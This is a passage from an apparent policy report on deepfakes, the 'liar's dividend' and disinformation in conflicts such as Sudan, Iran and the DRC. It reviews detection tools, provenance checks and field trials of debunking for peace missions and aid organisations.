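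Most of these commenters rejected the fake because of who posted it and which side they supported, not because they could hear it was synthetic. Mohamed concludes that a more realistic fake with a better publication strategy might succeed. This was not an experiment, and the most-liked comments on X are a weak guide to what Sudanese people in general believed.

Even an openly labelled fake can deceive people later. In the same month, a member of the public used AI to make a recording in which the RSF's leader, Hemedti, appeared to conspire with civilian politicians. It was labelled as AI-generated, but other people shared it as authentic, and Sudan's national television promoted it.

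Most of the false material that Mohamed describes was text or real footage taken out of context. If people judge a clip mainly by who shares it and whether it fits what they already think, better picture quality does little to make it more believable. The Malian helicopter video consisted only of real footage and a false claim about it.

### How true evidence becomes easier to deny

A wrongdoer who benefits from dismissing true evidence as fake collects what the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Suppose soldiers shell a village during a ceasefire and a resident films them:

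1. People already know that AI can produce realistic video, so a claim that the film is fake sounds possible.
2. The commander says AI made it. He offers no evidence, and the claim costs him almost nothing.
3. His supporters now have a reason to go on defending him. Other people, who cannot check, may decide that nobody can know.
4. The resident has to prove where and when the film was made, perhaps at the risk of being identified.
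5. Experts may confirm days later that it is genuine, but by then the pressure on the commander may have eased.

According to Gregory, about a third of the cases that reach WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of experts who examine suspicious media, involve people denying that a real event happened. Specialists who could be exposing fakes therefore spend much of their time defending genuine material. Because the group receives important and disputed cases, the figure doesn't measure how often people dismiss real footage in general.

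Harmless uses of AI can also cast doubt on real events. Gregory describes people sharpening a real photograph with AI, a detection tool flagging it, and others then declaring the event invented. Someone may also make a joke image of a real protest, and people who discover that the image is fake may conclude that there was no protest.

### What five American experiments found

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments conducted with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real politician making an embarrassing remark. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed that people can no longer tell what is true, and another blamed political opponents to rally supporters. In four of the experiments,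 the comparison group saw no response from the politician.

Both versions worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively, averaged over the experiments. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more supportive.

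Dismissing real video evidence as fake mostly failed. Two experiments each tested two versions of this excuse, and only one of the four results showed a clear gain, of 0.14 standard deviations. That gain came from the version that blamed opponents, tested just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong.

The false claims also did not reduce trust in the media compared with the politician staying silent, though this trust was already low. In the experiment with the clearest question, they reduced the share of people who thought the politician had made the remark from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent, but belief in the scandal did not change significantly in earlier experiments. Some people may therefore support a politician who calls a story fake even if they are not convinced that it is.

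Calling the story misinformation gained politicians more support than apologising, but not significantly more than simply denying it. Liars could already deny true stories before generative AI existed. The experiments therefore show that denial helps politicians, at least against text, but they don't show that deepfakes have made it more effective.

The results for video may be out of date, because the last experiment took place before convincing video generators became widely available. But an early case from Sudan is consistent with them. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and his allies, but investigators found it authentic. Of 105 popular comments that Mohamed examined, 91 per cent expressed distrust of Ardol's denial and only 2 per cent accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not imitate overlapping voices, inside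 jokes and local slang, an argument that is weaker now.

People can also disbelieve genuine video without the person in it claiming it is fake. Early in the war, supporters of Sudan's army claimed that Hemedti was dead and that recordings of him were fake. Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumour began, and 47 per cent either thought it was fake or were unsure. The video did not show Hemedti doing anything wrong. Mohamed attributes the disbelief partly to many people wanting Hemedti dead.

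### The photograph of the graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Accounts belonging to government opponents in the Iranian diaspora called the picture AI-generated, but investigators later established that it was authentic. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes how the bereaved then had to prove that their grief was real.

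The dispute was about a photograph of the graves, not footage of the strike. Proving it was genuine confirmed that people had dug those graves in Minab, but could not establish the exact death toll or who was responsible.

The case also differs from a simple liar's dividend because the people who called the photograph fake had not bombed the school. They distrusted the man who posted it, whose government had spent decades lying about its own violence and dismissing evidence of it as foreign fabrication. It was therefore reasonable to want confirmation, but not to declare the picture synthetic before anyone had checked. Whatever the accusers intended, the accusation could still help the attackers by casting doubt on the deaths.

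Such mistakes were likely, because five days into the war people were already sharing fakes as real and flagging real images as false, according to *AI on the frontlines*, a report by the EBU, a union of public broadcasters. Some accusations that an image is fake come with what looks like scientific proof. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) includes a purported heatmap analysis of a photograph from Iran, which resembles the output of forensic software.

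Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation can work even if it is later disproved, because it only has to create "an interval of doubt". This is plausible, but they do not measure how many people doubted the photograph or whether those people later changed their minds. Alimardani works for WITNESS, so the analysis is not independent of that organisation's account of the problem.

Their other examples show how fakes can discredit real victims. In April 2024 unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The altered picture then circulated as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. In April 2026 a commentator posted an AI image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the Iranian government's killing of protesters that January. The killings were real, but the fake picture helped the government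 argue that all the evidence was suspect.

### Ceasefire reports, appeals and abuse investigations

Missions are vulnerable to this kind of doubt because much of their work is reporting what happened. A ceasefire monitor, for example, may report that one side has moved artillery into a forbidden area. Such reports are mostly text, and denial worked best against text in the American experiments. If the accused side says the mission invented the violation, diplomats may have satellite images or other sources to check, but most residents will not. Even temporary doubt is dangerous, because fighters may retaliate within hours while careful verification takes days.

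Suspicion of AI can lead people to doubt genuine appeals for money. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation. They pointed to the garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Alimardani and Rigot explain that such misspellings are common on mass-produced textiles, but Ismail still spent hours arguing that he was real. An aid agency that shares a genuine photograph of a hungry child could face the same accusation.

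Arguments about aid can also continue when footage is authentic. In May 2025 a video showed crowds cheering for food at a site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an operation backed by the United States and Israel and outside the UN system. Social media users called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot consider the footage real but find its message, that Palestinians welcomed the foundation, deceptive. Critics had good reason to distrust the foundation, but calling the video synthetic was the wrong objection.

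Disbelieving a warning can be deadly. During Israel's attacks on Iran in June 2025, many residents did not know whether to trust Israeli evacuation notices, and AI-generated emergency alerts circulated alongside official messages. Peacekeepers also need civilians to believe them immediately when they say which road is safe.

People accused of abuses can dismiss real evidence as fake in court as well as in public. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, considers a commander who answers a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges reject it, because prosecutors may have to spend time and money proving that the file is genuine, and the witness who filmed it may have lost the phone.

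Peacekeepers can make the same excuse. If a resident films soldiers from a mission beating a detainee, their commander has an obvious motive to call the video AI-generated, and the mission has a motive to believe him. If the mission dismissed the video without investigating, it would benefit from the liar's dividend and wrong the victim.

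## Can generated content be detected where connections are poor?

Investigators can sometimes detect generated content where connections are poor, but rarely from the file alone. A clip that reaches a field officer through WhatsApp has usually lost much of the fine detail and embedded information that detection software needs. Investigators have four main methods and can learn something different from each.

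| Method | What it can show | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The file resembles known AI output | Compression, noise, new AI models, unfamiliar languages |
| Watermark or provenance record | A particular tool or camera made the file | Many tools add no mark, and copying can remove it |
| Open-source verification | Where and when something happened, and who posted it first | Few reference pictures of remote places, slow internet |
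| Network detection | Accounts are secretly acting together | Closed groups, restricted data |

### Classifiers and compressed video

A classifier is a program that developers train on real and generated examples until it can tell them apart. It gives each new file a score and labels the file fake if the score passes a threshold. It often relies on clues that people can't see, such as regular patterns in the fine detail of a picture or slight inconsistencies between video frames.

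Social media platforms shrink and compress files to save bandwidth and storage. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2025), this significantly degrades the traces classifiers need. A clip may go through this many times as people repost it. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), a benchmark of 10,000 clips, imitates this by re-encoding each video up to 20 times, using settings measured on real uploads to WhatsApp, TikTok, X and three other platforms.

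The damage from compression varies. In *Celeb-DF++* (2025), video detectors' performance fell by an average of 2.2 per cent under moderate compression and 7.5 per cent under stronger compression. A newer detector, described in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), kept an average AUC above 92 per cent after ordinary compression. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher fake score than a randomly chosen real clip, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

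Results were much worse for crisis videos put through simulated sharing. Liang and colleagues put 150 real clips and 1,350 matching fakes through several kinds of processing, one of which re-encoded every clip twice. Under the full simulation, seven detectors averaged only 2.8 per cent on T@5%, which normally means the share of fakes caught when a detector is allowed to wrongly flag 5 per cent of real clips. Random guessing would score 5 per cent.

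### Are tools 85 to 90 per cent accurate?

Sam Gregory of WITNESS estimates that AI detection tools are about 85 to 90 per cent accurate at best, when the file is high-quality, has not passed through a messaging app, and is in English, Spanish or another major language. Two recent tests suggest that this estimate is roughly right for good commercial tools on still images, but too high for many other tools and for video.

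*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 232 images and 173 videos that people had shared on social media, mostly about American politics. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 images chosen because they were difficult, including face swaps and real scenes edited with AI.

| Tool | Political images (Lin and colleagues) | Political videos (Lin and colleagues) | Difficult images (Deshmukh and colleagues) |
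|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Not tested | Not tested | 96% |
| Reality Defender | 94% | Not tested | 85% |
| Incode | 91% | 77% | Not tested |
| AI or Not | 89% | 75% | Not tested |
| Hive | 84% | 45% | 45% |
| Sightengine | Not tested | Not tested | 41% |
| Answering "fake" every time | 86% | 82% | 79% |

Most of the test items were fake, so a program that called everything fake would have scored well. None of the three video tools did better than such a program would have. Incode's figures also leave out files in which it could not find a large enough face. Because it relies on faces, it is little use for footage of an explosion or a convoy.

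An accuracy score also does not show which kinds of mistake a tool makes. Hive missed 66 per cent of the fake videos, but the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about three of the 32 real ones. Among the difficult images, it missed about 70 per cent of the fakes and flagged none of the 21 real pictures. In these tests, a flag from Hive was therefore useful evidence that an item was fake, but the absence of a flag was little evidence that it was real. JamiiCheck relied on a flag from Hive when it judged the video of Uganda's former health minister to be a deepfake.

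Other tools often flag real pictures as AI-generated. In spring 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran 15 authentic photographs from the US–Iran war through five detectors. Ten of the 75 verdicts (13 per cent) were wrong, and six of those errors came from one tool, ScamAI.

Earlier tests were no more encouraging. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a benchmark of deepfakes that circulated in 2024, on which no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found that fewer than half of the detectors tested had an AUC above 60 per cent. After more than 1,000 tests for The New York Times, Thompson (2026) reported in *Do tools that claim to detect AI fakes work?* that the tools had several strengths but many weaknesses. The newspaper concluded that detectors can help confirm a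 suspicion but cannot establish for certain whether content is fake.

Commercial detection services require staff to upload the file, which may be slow or impossible in offices with poor connections. Free detectors can run on a local computer if it is powerful enough, but most perform much worse. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, the median AUC was 90 per cent for commercial services and 57 per cent for free detectors.

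### Noisy audio and local languages

*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reports that audio was the most common kind of AI manipulation among the cases WITNESS's experts handled in 2025, and the hardest to assess. Background noise and people talking over one another made the detection tools' results less certain. Some files were recordings of a recording playing on another device. The tools also did worse on languages missing from their training data, such as Libyan Arabic.

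Suitable training can make detectors of fake Arabic audio much more accurate. Researchers usually measure audio detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. In a 2026 competition, the organisers' basic system had an equal error rate of 14.5 per cent across Arabic dialects and 27.1 per cent on degraded audio. Farhadipour, Vukovic and Motlicek (2026), in *UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026*, reduced these to 2.0 and 1.0 per cent.

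Much of the gain on degraded audio came from adding noise, echo and distortion to the training recordings. One detector trained without these effects had an error rate of 17.3 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for a similar one trained with them. But the final system adjusted its scores using the whole batch of test files, which an officer with a single voice note could not do. Farhadipour and colleagues also warn that their results apply only to the conditions of the competition.

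Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, ran 11 free detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages. The best detector caught 99.6 per cent of the Swahili fakes, the worst caught 0.2 per cent, and the median was 28 per cent. The median for English was only 13 per cent, so a lack of Swahili training data cannot be the only problem.

Even the 99.6 per cent result is less impressive than it looks, because the test contained no real Swahili recordings and so could not measure false alarms. A detector that labelled nearly every recording fake would also score highly on it. On the other recordings that Borodin and colleagues used to set the tested detector's threshold, it had an equal error rate of about 41 per cent.

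The gap between languages is smaller for better systems. *AT-ADD* (2026), a competition covering 96 languages, grouped languages by the number of clips available for training. The top five systems averaged 81.7 per cent on the languages with the fewest clips and 86.8 per cent on those with the most, while the best system scored 90.2 and 91.8 per cent. New speakers and new generators can matter more than language. *XMAD-Bench* (Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors were nearly perfect on familiar data but sometimes did no better than chance when the speakers, generators and recording sources were all new.

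### What a flag means for a field officer

Suppose a tool correctly classifies 90 per cent of both real and fake clips, and an office checks 1,000 clips, of which 50 are fake. The tool flags 45 of the fakes but also 95 of the 950 real clips, so only 45 of the 140 flagged clips (32 per cent) are fake. If 500 of the 1,000 clips were fake, the same tool would flag 500 clips, of which 450 (90 per cent) would be fake.

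The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of clips that are fake, s is the share of fakes the tool catches, and f is the share of real clips it wrongly flags. The table also includes a weaker tool, such as an office might have for compressed video.

| Tool right on real and fake clips | Fakes among 1,000 clips | Clips flagged | Flags that are correct |
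|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 140 | 45 (32%) |
| 90% | 500 | 500 | 450 (90%) |
| 75% | 50 | 275 | about 38 (14%) |
| 75% | 500 | 500 | 375 (75%) |

An officer who runs every incoming clip through a detector will therefore get mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Some of the wrongly flagged clips may be genuine evidence of an attack, or of misconduct by the mission's own soldiers. A flag is more likely to be correct when the officer already has a separate reason to doubt the clip, such as a building that does not match the claimed location, because a larger share of such clips are fake. For the same reason, a clean result is less reliable for those clips. With the 90 per cent tool, 5 of the 860 unflagged clips are fake when fakes are rare, compared with 50 of 500 when half the clips are fake.

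Gregory says synthetic content has grown from a small part of fact-checkers' work to potentially the majority in the current Middle East conflicts. But fact-checkers mostly see material that somebody already doubts, so fakes probably make up a much smaller share of all the clips that reach an aid office in Ituri.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the Arabic competition, detectors that Farhadipour and colleagues built on the same speech model gave very similar scores, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.97. If two such detectors agree, the officer learns little more than from one alone.

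### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a signal that a generator adds to its output. Google's SynthID adds watermarks to images, sound and video that people do not notice but Google's software can detect. Anyone can check a file through the Gemini chatbot, and Google has been adding the check to Chrome and Search. Gregory calls the tool "quite transparent and effective" and says it identifies much of the AI-generated content about the conflict in Iran.

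Finding a SynthID watermark is strong evidence that AI was involved, but not finding one proves very little. SynthID recognises only content made with Google's tools. The EBU warns that it can be unreliable on heavily compressed or edited files, and saw it miss an AI image that had been photographed on a screen. The IFRC says people can easily bypass or remove watermarks. A propagandist can also choose a generator that doesn't add them.

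C2PA is a technical standard for attaching a signed provenance record to a file. Gregory compares the record to a recipe. It can show that a camera took the picture, that someone edited it, or that AI made part of it. The cryptographic signature lets software check whether anyone has since changed the file or the record.

A signed record of a photograph's origin can help a mission defend a genuine picture that others call fake. AI-content detectors are less useful for this. But few cameras and apps create these records consistently, so a missing record does not make a picture suspicious. A signed photograph can still carry a false caption, and a record that includes the photographer's name or exact location could endanger them.

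### What WhatsApp removes and hides

Phones usually store metadata in a photo's file, including the time, the type of phone and sometimes the location. When someone sends a photo in the ordinary way, WhatsApp makes a smaller copy and normally leaves out most of the metadata, including any C2PA record. The date on the recipient's copy may show only when it arrived. Removing metadata protects people who don't want to reveal where they live, but makes it harder to prove that a photo is genuine.

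Sending a photo or clip as a document usually preserves the original file. An officer who receives an important clip should ask for the original as a document, and ask who filmed it or where the sender got it. Both may be impossible after many people have forwarded the clip. In June 2025, WITNESS's experts received a clip of Israeli strikes on a Tehran street that someone had made by filming security footage on a monitor. The clip lacked the original metadata, and filming the screen had blurred the traces that detectors use.

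WhatsApp also encrypts messages on the sender's phone so that only the recipients' phones can decrypt them. Neither the company nor outside researchers can search a group's conversations for false claims. They see only what members report or pass on.

Public posts are becoming harder to monitor too. Karl Aberer, whose company LinkAlong sells monitoring software, writes in the IFRC's report that platforms increasingly restrict access to their data and that harmful stories often move to encrypted or closed services.

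### Checking place, time and source

Investigators can check a clip without deciding whether it looks artificial. This is called open-source verification because it relies mainly on information that anyone can obtain. Suppose a video supposedly shows peacekeepers delivering rifles near Goma:

1. An investigator searches for still frames from the video, in case an older copy exists.
2. She compares the hills, buildings and road signs with maps, satellite images and other photographs.
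3. She checks the shadows and weather against the claimed date, and looks for other reports of the delivery.
4. She traces the clip to the earliest account that posted it and asks where it came from.

Image searches and comparisons with satellite maps work on falsely captioned footage as well as on synthetic video. Compression affects these checks less than it affects classifiers, because a hill is still recognisable after the fine pixel patterns are lost. They work less well on a synthetic scene set in an ordinary room or field, which has no distinctive features to match. Searching for images and loading satellite maps also take time and require a good connection.

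Local people can do part of this work by telephone. They may know that the village has no bridge like the one in the video, or that no patrol came that day. If a voice note seems to come from the district chief, someone can call him. Gregory recommends that humanitarian organisations invest in verification by communities. He calls telling people to look harder at images "terrible" guidance, because the visible glitches are rapidly disappearing.

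A recording with no trace of AI may still be false, because some fakes involve a human impersonator. To identify the speaker, specialists can compare the recording with authentic samples of the person's voice. In one Bolivian case, they cloned a businessman's voice and compared the clone with the disputed recording. Wojciak and anlen note that authentic samples may be hard to find for lesser-known public figures, and a village chief may have no public recordings at all.

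### WITNESS's response team

The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which WITNESS started in March 2023, connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with forensic specialists. It has handled cases in countries including Ghana and Sudan, and examined a suspected deepfake of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré. Its specialists can use several tools and explain results that would mislead a beginner. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video in a court case against protesters. The specialists found that it had reacted to blurred sections and a red circle someone had added to point out a detail.

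Even specialists cannot always tell whether content is AI-generated. In 2025 they examined a video that appeared to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks with Ukraine. Its resolution was too low for their tools to give a conclusive result, Wojciak and anlen report. The specialists sometimes did not know the local language and had to rely on the tools alone. A mission could ask such a team to check a recording that might restart fighting, but not every voice note its staff receive.

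Gregory advises organisations to explain any remaining uncertainty, for example by saying that the technical analysis gave 85 per cent confidence and that interviews helped to fill the gap. If they claimed certainty and were wrong, hostile groups would have a real error to use against them.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. On X they often ask Grok, which Gregory calls fundamentally flawed for this purpose. He says AI fact-checks during the Middle East conflicts have been inaccurate and have misrepresented what humanitarian agencies were doing, but he does not say how often.

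In September 2025, Lin and colleagues found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 85 to 89 per cent of political images, but only 69 to 74 per cent of videos. On images and videos combined, none was more accurate than labelling everything fake. Newer models do not necessarily solve the problem. On the difficult images from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 caught only 35 per cent of the fakes, though it wrongly flagged none of the real pictures. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, labelled all 21 real pictures fake.

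Some chatbots can search the web, which may help with a picture of a famous politician that a fact-checker has already examined, but there may be nothing to find about a new photograph of a clinic in Ituri. A chatbot can still help by translating a sign in the picture or suggesting search terms, because an officer can check those answers separately.

### CDAC Network and Valent in Sudan

Network detection identifies linked accounts by their behaviour, so it can work whether people or language models write the posts. Investigators look for signs such as accounts that publish the same claim within minutes of each other, repeatedly share the same links or were created on the same day.

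CDAC Network's *Strengthening Sudan’s information environment with AI* describes how its project with Valent applies this approach to Sudan. Valent uses its model to look for inauthentic networks and the stories they promote. CDAC Network interprets the results and adds information about places and risks to civilians. Emergency Response Rooms and Sudanese NGOs help design the tools and check the findings against what they see locally.

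The project gives responders analysis in Arabic and English to help them decide what is safe. It also helps them plan replies and provides Arabic material intended to dispel myths and protect volunteers. If a network began calling kitchen volunteers spies, for example, a warning could give an Emergency Response Room time to reconsider who travels or how it announces a delivery.

*Flooding the zone*, CDAC Network's March 2026 account of the pilot, reports that the model was good at finding patterns within a predefined set of networks. It could not determine whether accounts outside that set were authentic, how far a story travelled beyond those networks, or what harm it did. A volunteer could therefore learn from the model that a network was spreading an accusation against her kitchen, but not whether the men at the next checkpoint believed it.

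Training the model to recognise risks to civilians and connect everyday speech with humanitarian terms took a long time. Humanitarian staff also struggled to understand how it reached its conclusions. Local responders and international partners found that the results generally matched what they saw, which is encouraging but does not show how often the model was wrong. Responders can often confirm that a rumour is circulating, but they have more difficulty telling whether the accounts behind it are fake.

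CDAC Network reports promising signs of benefits ranging from volunteers' safety to resource planning, but neither partner is a disinterested judge. Valent supplied the model and has a commercial interest in showing that inauthentic networks are common and that its product finds them. CDAC Network helped run the project it assessed. An outside team could test the model by examining a random sample of flagged and unflagged accounts. It would need to count false alarms carefully, because if most accounts are genuine, even a fairly accurate model could label many real critics of aid agencies as fake.

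Poor connections also limit the project. Emergency Response Rooms and Sudanese NGOs have extremely limited internet access, so a warning may not reach the volunteers it concerns in time. CDAC Network recommends paying for secure satellite internet, equipment and shared places to connect. It also recommends strengthening local radio.

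## Which answers from missions and aid organisations work?

Corrections can make people less likely to believe a false claim, and naming the claim to refute it seems to do more good than harm when most people have already heard it. Field trials support both points, but they dealt with rumours about health and politics. None measured whether patrols got past roadblocks or whether fewer people attacked burial teams, so missions and aid organisations know more about how to change beliefs than about how to protect their staff.

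### From a rumour to a reply

By 2022 the Security Council had addressed disinformation in the mandates of its four largest missions, according to the International Peace Institute (2022). In 2023 the UN's peacekeeping department created an Information Integrity Unit to train staff, follow trends and advise missions. The department's policy of December 2024 requires every mission to monitor, analyse and answer false claims and hate speech, and to evaluate the results. The policy is due for review this month.

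MONUSCO's *Ituri* (2026) describes a typical claim. In Mambasa, a town in the eastern DRC, people said the mission was supplying machetes to the Allied Democratic Forces, a rebel group affiliated with Islamic State. Some young people believed it and blocked the mission's movements. Under the UN Department of Peace Operations policy, a mission would handle such a claim as follows:

1. Patrols and community liaison assistants hear the story and put it in their daily reports. The communications section looks for it online and in the media. An operations centre combines the reports.
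2. Analysts ask who is spreading the story, how they are doing it and what exactly they allege. They look for fake accounts and judge the likely harm, with imminent danger to people coming first.
3. A working group proposes a response to the mission's leaders. The chief of staff normally convenes it, and it includes military, police, political and human rights staff. A smaller group can act in a fast-moving crisis.
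4. The mission replies where the story is circulating, in the local language and if possible through a native speaker. If a politician is behind the story, political staff may also ask that person to stop.
5. The mission checks whether the reply helped, for example by surveying residents or counting blocked patrols.

The policy allows missions to ask influencers or religious leaders to reject a false claim, sometimes in "non branded" messages that don't carry the mission's name. It also bans clandestine activity, which it defines as activity hidden because it breaks UN rules. An unbranded message may comply with that ban, but residents who discovered the mission's part in it might see little difference between the mission and the Russian network that paid journalists in Bangui.

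Evaluation is difficult because the easiest numbers to collect are the least useful. *Responses, Evaluation and Reporting on the Information Environment* (2025) advises missions not to rely on software that sorts posts into positive and negative, since its results can mislead. A count of blocked patrols is more useful, but it may also fall because patrols changed their route or the rebels moved away.

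The Red Cross movement has similar aims but relies more on private contacts. The ICRC's *Addressing Harmful Information in Conflict Settings*, a framework for humanitarian organisations, suggests criteria for deciding whether a response is needed. The ICRC raises harmful information confidentially with the armed forces or groups that spread it, whereas a UN mission can also report them to the Security Council.

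Since 2026 the Swiss Red Cross has hosted a Movement Hub on Harmful Information, which shares tools and training among national societies. *Building the Movement’s strategic and operational preparedness to address harmful information* (2026), a draft resolution from June by the ICRC, the IFRC and the Swiss Red Cross, rules out censorship and calls volunteers "trust brokers". Because volunteers live among the people they help, they are believable but also easy to find. The draft therefore asks for them to receive insurance and psychological support as well as training.

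### What field trials have measured

Debunking corrects a false claim after it has spread, while prebunking warns people about a false claim or a deceptive technique before they encounter it. Researchers have tested both outside the laboratory in poorer countries, and have also tested long radio campaigns.

| Place | What people received | When researchers measured the effect | Evidence on behaviour |
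|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | Two WhatsApp messages, a week apart | Three days after each message | An indirect question about breaking lockdown |
| Sierra Leone | Four audio dramas on WhatsApp | Eight weeks after the first interviews | People's own reports of drinking treated water |
| South Africa | Three fact-checks a fortnight for six months | At the end of the six months | People's own reports of following COVID-19 rules |
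| Bihar, India | A four-month school course | Up to four months after the course | Stated health preferences |
| Burkina Faso | A radio campaign lasting two and a half years | Over the course of the campaign | Contraceptive use and births |

*Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) reports an experiment with Kubatana, a civil society group in Zimbabwe with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. One message explained how social distancing slows COVID-19, and the other debunked a fake cure. The experiment randomised which subscribers got each message on Monday and which on Saturday. In a survey sent to all subscribers on Thursday, the share of correct answers was about 7 percentage points higher among those who had already received the relevant message.

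The survey also measured lockdown-breaking without asking anyone to admit to it. Some respondents saw a list of four harmless activities, and others saw the same list plus a visit to friends or family. Each reported only how many of the activities they had done. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who had made a visit, which was 37 per cent among people still waiting for the message and 7 per cent among those who had received it.

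A fall of 30 points is surprisingly large for one message. Only 1 to 2 per cent of subscribers answered the survey, so the estimate is imprecise. Everyone surveyed had also chosen to hear from Kubatana, whereas many people in Ituri would not sign up for messages from the Ebola response. Replies halved in the second week, perhaps because subscribers were tiring of the extra messages.

*Debunking highly prevalent health misinformation using audio dramas delivered by WhatsApp* (Winters, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial in Sierra Leone, which compared two ways of correcting a false belief. The researchers recruited 736 adults in Freetown, the capital, about half of whom thought mosquitoes caused typhoid. A well-known local theatre group recorded the dramas in Krio, the common language. One version mentioned the false belief and explained why it was wrong, and the other gave only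 the correct facts. A control group heard about breastfeeding.

Compared with the control group, the odds of believing the mosquito story were 71 per cent lower among people sent the version that named it, and 39 per cent lower among those sent the facts alone. If half the control group believed the story, about 22 per cent of the first group and 38 per cent of the second would believe it. The result for the facts alone narrowly missed the trial's threshold for statistical significance. Both results include people who never listened. Although the researchers paid for participants' mobile data, 30 per cent heard no episode.

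In South Africa, researchers tested whether regular fact-checks help people recognise falsehoods that the fact-checks have not covered. The fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent the checks over WhatsApp as one-sentence texts or short podcasts, and 4,543 people completed the final survey. Recipients became slightly better at telling true stories from false ones (by 0.06 standard deviations) and slightly more sceptical of conspiracy theories (by 0.11). They improved mostly by rejecting more false stories, without becoming more suspicious of true ones.

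These gains appeared only among people who could earn money by answering quizzes about the fact-checks. Others who received the same material followed it much less closely and learned little. The texts worked at least as well as the podcasts, which is useful where data is expensive. Recipients did not start checking more claims themselves or change where they got their news. The researchers planned to survey the same people again six months to a year later.

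Longer courses can have longer-lasting effects. In Bihar, Priyadarshi Amar, Sumitra Badrinathan and colleagues tested lessons on health misinformation with 13,500 pupils in 583 villages. The pupils became better at recognising false claims, and the improvement lasted at least four months after the course. The benefit extended to political claims, which the lessons had not covered, and to the pupils' parents. Such a course needs working schools and a cooperative government. It can prepare a district for an epidemic, but it takes too long to counter a new rumour.

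The trial in Burkina Faso has the strongest evidence on behaviour. Rachel Glennerster, Joanna Murray and Victor Pouliquen randomly chose which of 16 community radio stations would broadcast a family planning campaign. The campaign changed what women believed about contraceptives, and use of modern contraception rose by 5.9 percentage points in the areas that received it. They also gave radios to some women. Among those women, contraceptive use fell by 5.2 points in areas without the campaign, so access to radio did not help by itself.

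Other radio evidence is weaker. *Public engagement in Malawi through a health-talk radio programme ‘Umoyo nkukambirana’* reports better knowledge and fewer misconceptions among listeners, but draws on focus groups and text messages rather than a randomised comparison. Men sent 64 per cent of the messages, so a mission that judged local opinion from a phone-in could be hearing mainly from men.

Nobody in Freetown had much to gain from defending the claim that mosquitoes cause typhoid, but a paid network like the one in Bangui could answer every correction with a new accusation. These trials do not show how well corrections hold up against that. Future trials could also measure behaviour, which is firmer evidence than survey answers. In India, Favaretti, Pillai and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of WhatsApp based debunking reminders on follow-up visit attendance*, recorded whether patients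 with high blood pressure came back to the clinic. A vaccination team could count refusals in the same way.

### Radio, young creators and village brigades

Much of what missions do has not been tested in such a trial. Radio Okapi, which the UN mission in the DRC founded with the Swiss media foundation Hirondelle in 2002, broadcasts news in French and the country's four national languages. A large audience would show that people want its news, but not that they believe what it says about the mission. The station belongs to the mission, so people who distrust the peacekeepers may discount its denials.

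In Bunia, the centre of the 2026 Ebola outbreak, the journalist Vérité Johnson started a daily 45-minute programme on Radio Télévision Mont Bleu. Health specialists give updates and residents call in with questions, according to Newsday (2026). The specialists learn from the calls which rumours are circulating, so the programme also serves as social listening, the systematic tracking of what people say about a response. Johnson acknowledged in June that some residents were still resisting. The epidemic kept growing, but it might have grown faster without the programme.

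Missions have also trained young people to make their own content. In 2023 MONUSCO supported a workshop for 30 of them in Kinshasa, which a trainer said was meant to create "a digital army capable of detecting false information". "Relay clubs" then passed their videos on to friends and contacts. In Mali, MINUSMA held a festival for bloggers that drew nearly 400 people in early June 2023. UN News, the UN's own news service, describes these events but gives no results beyond attendance. The Malian government still wanted MINUSMA to leave, and the Security Council ended the mission later that month, but this does not show whether the festival helped against disinformation.

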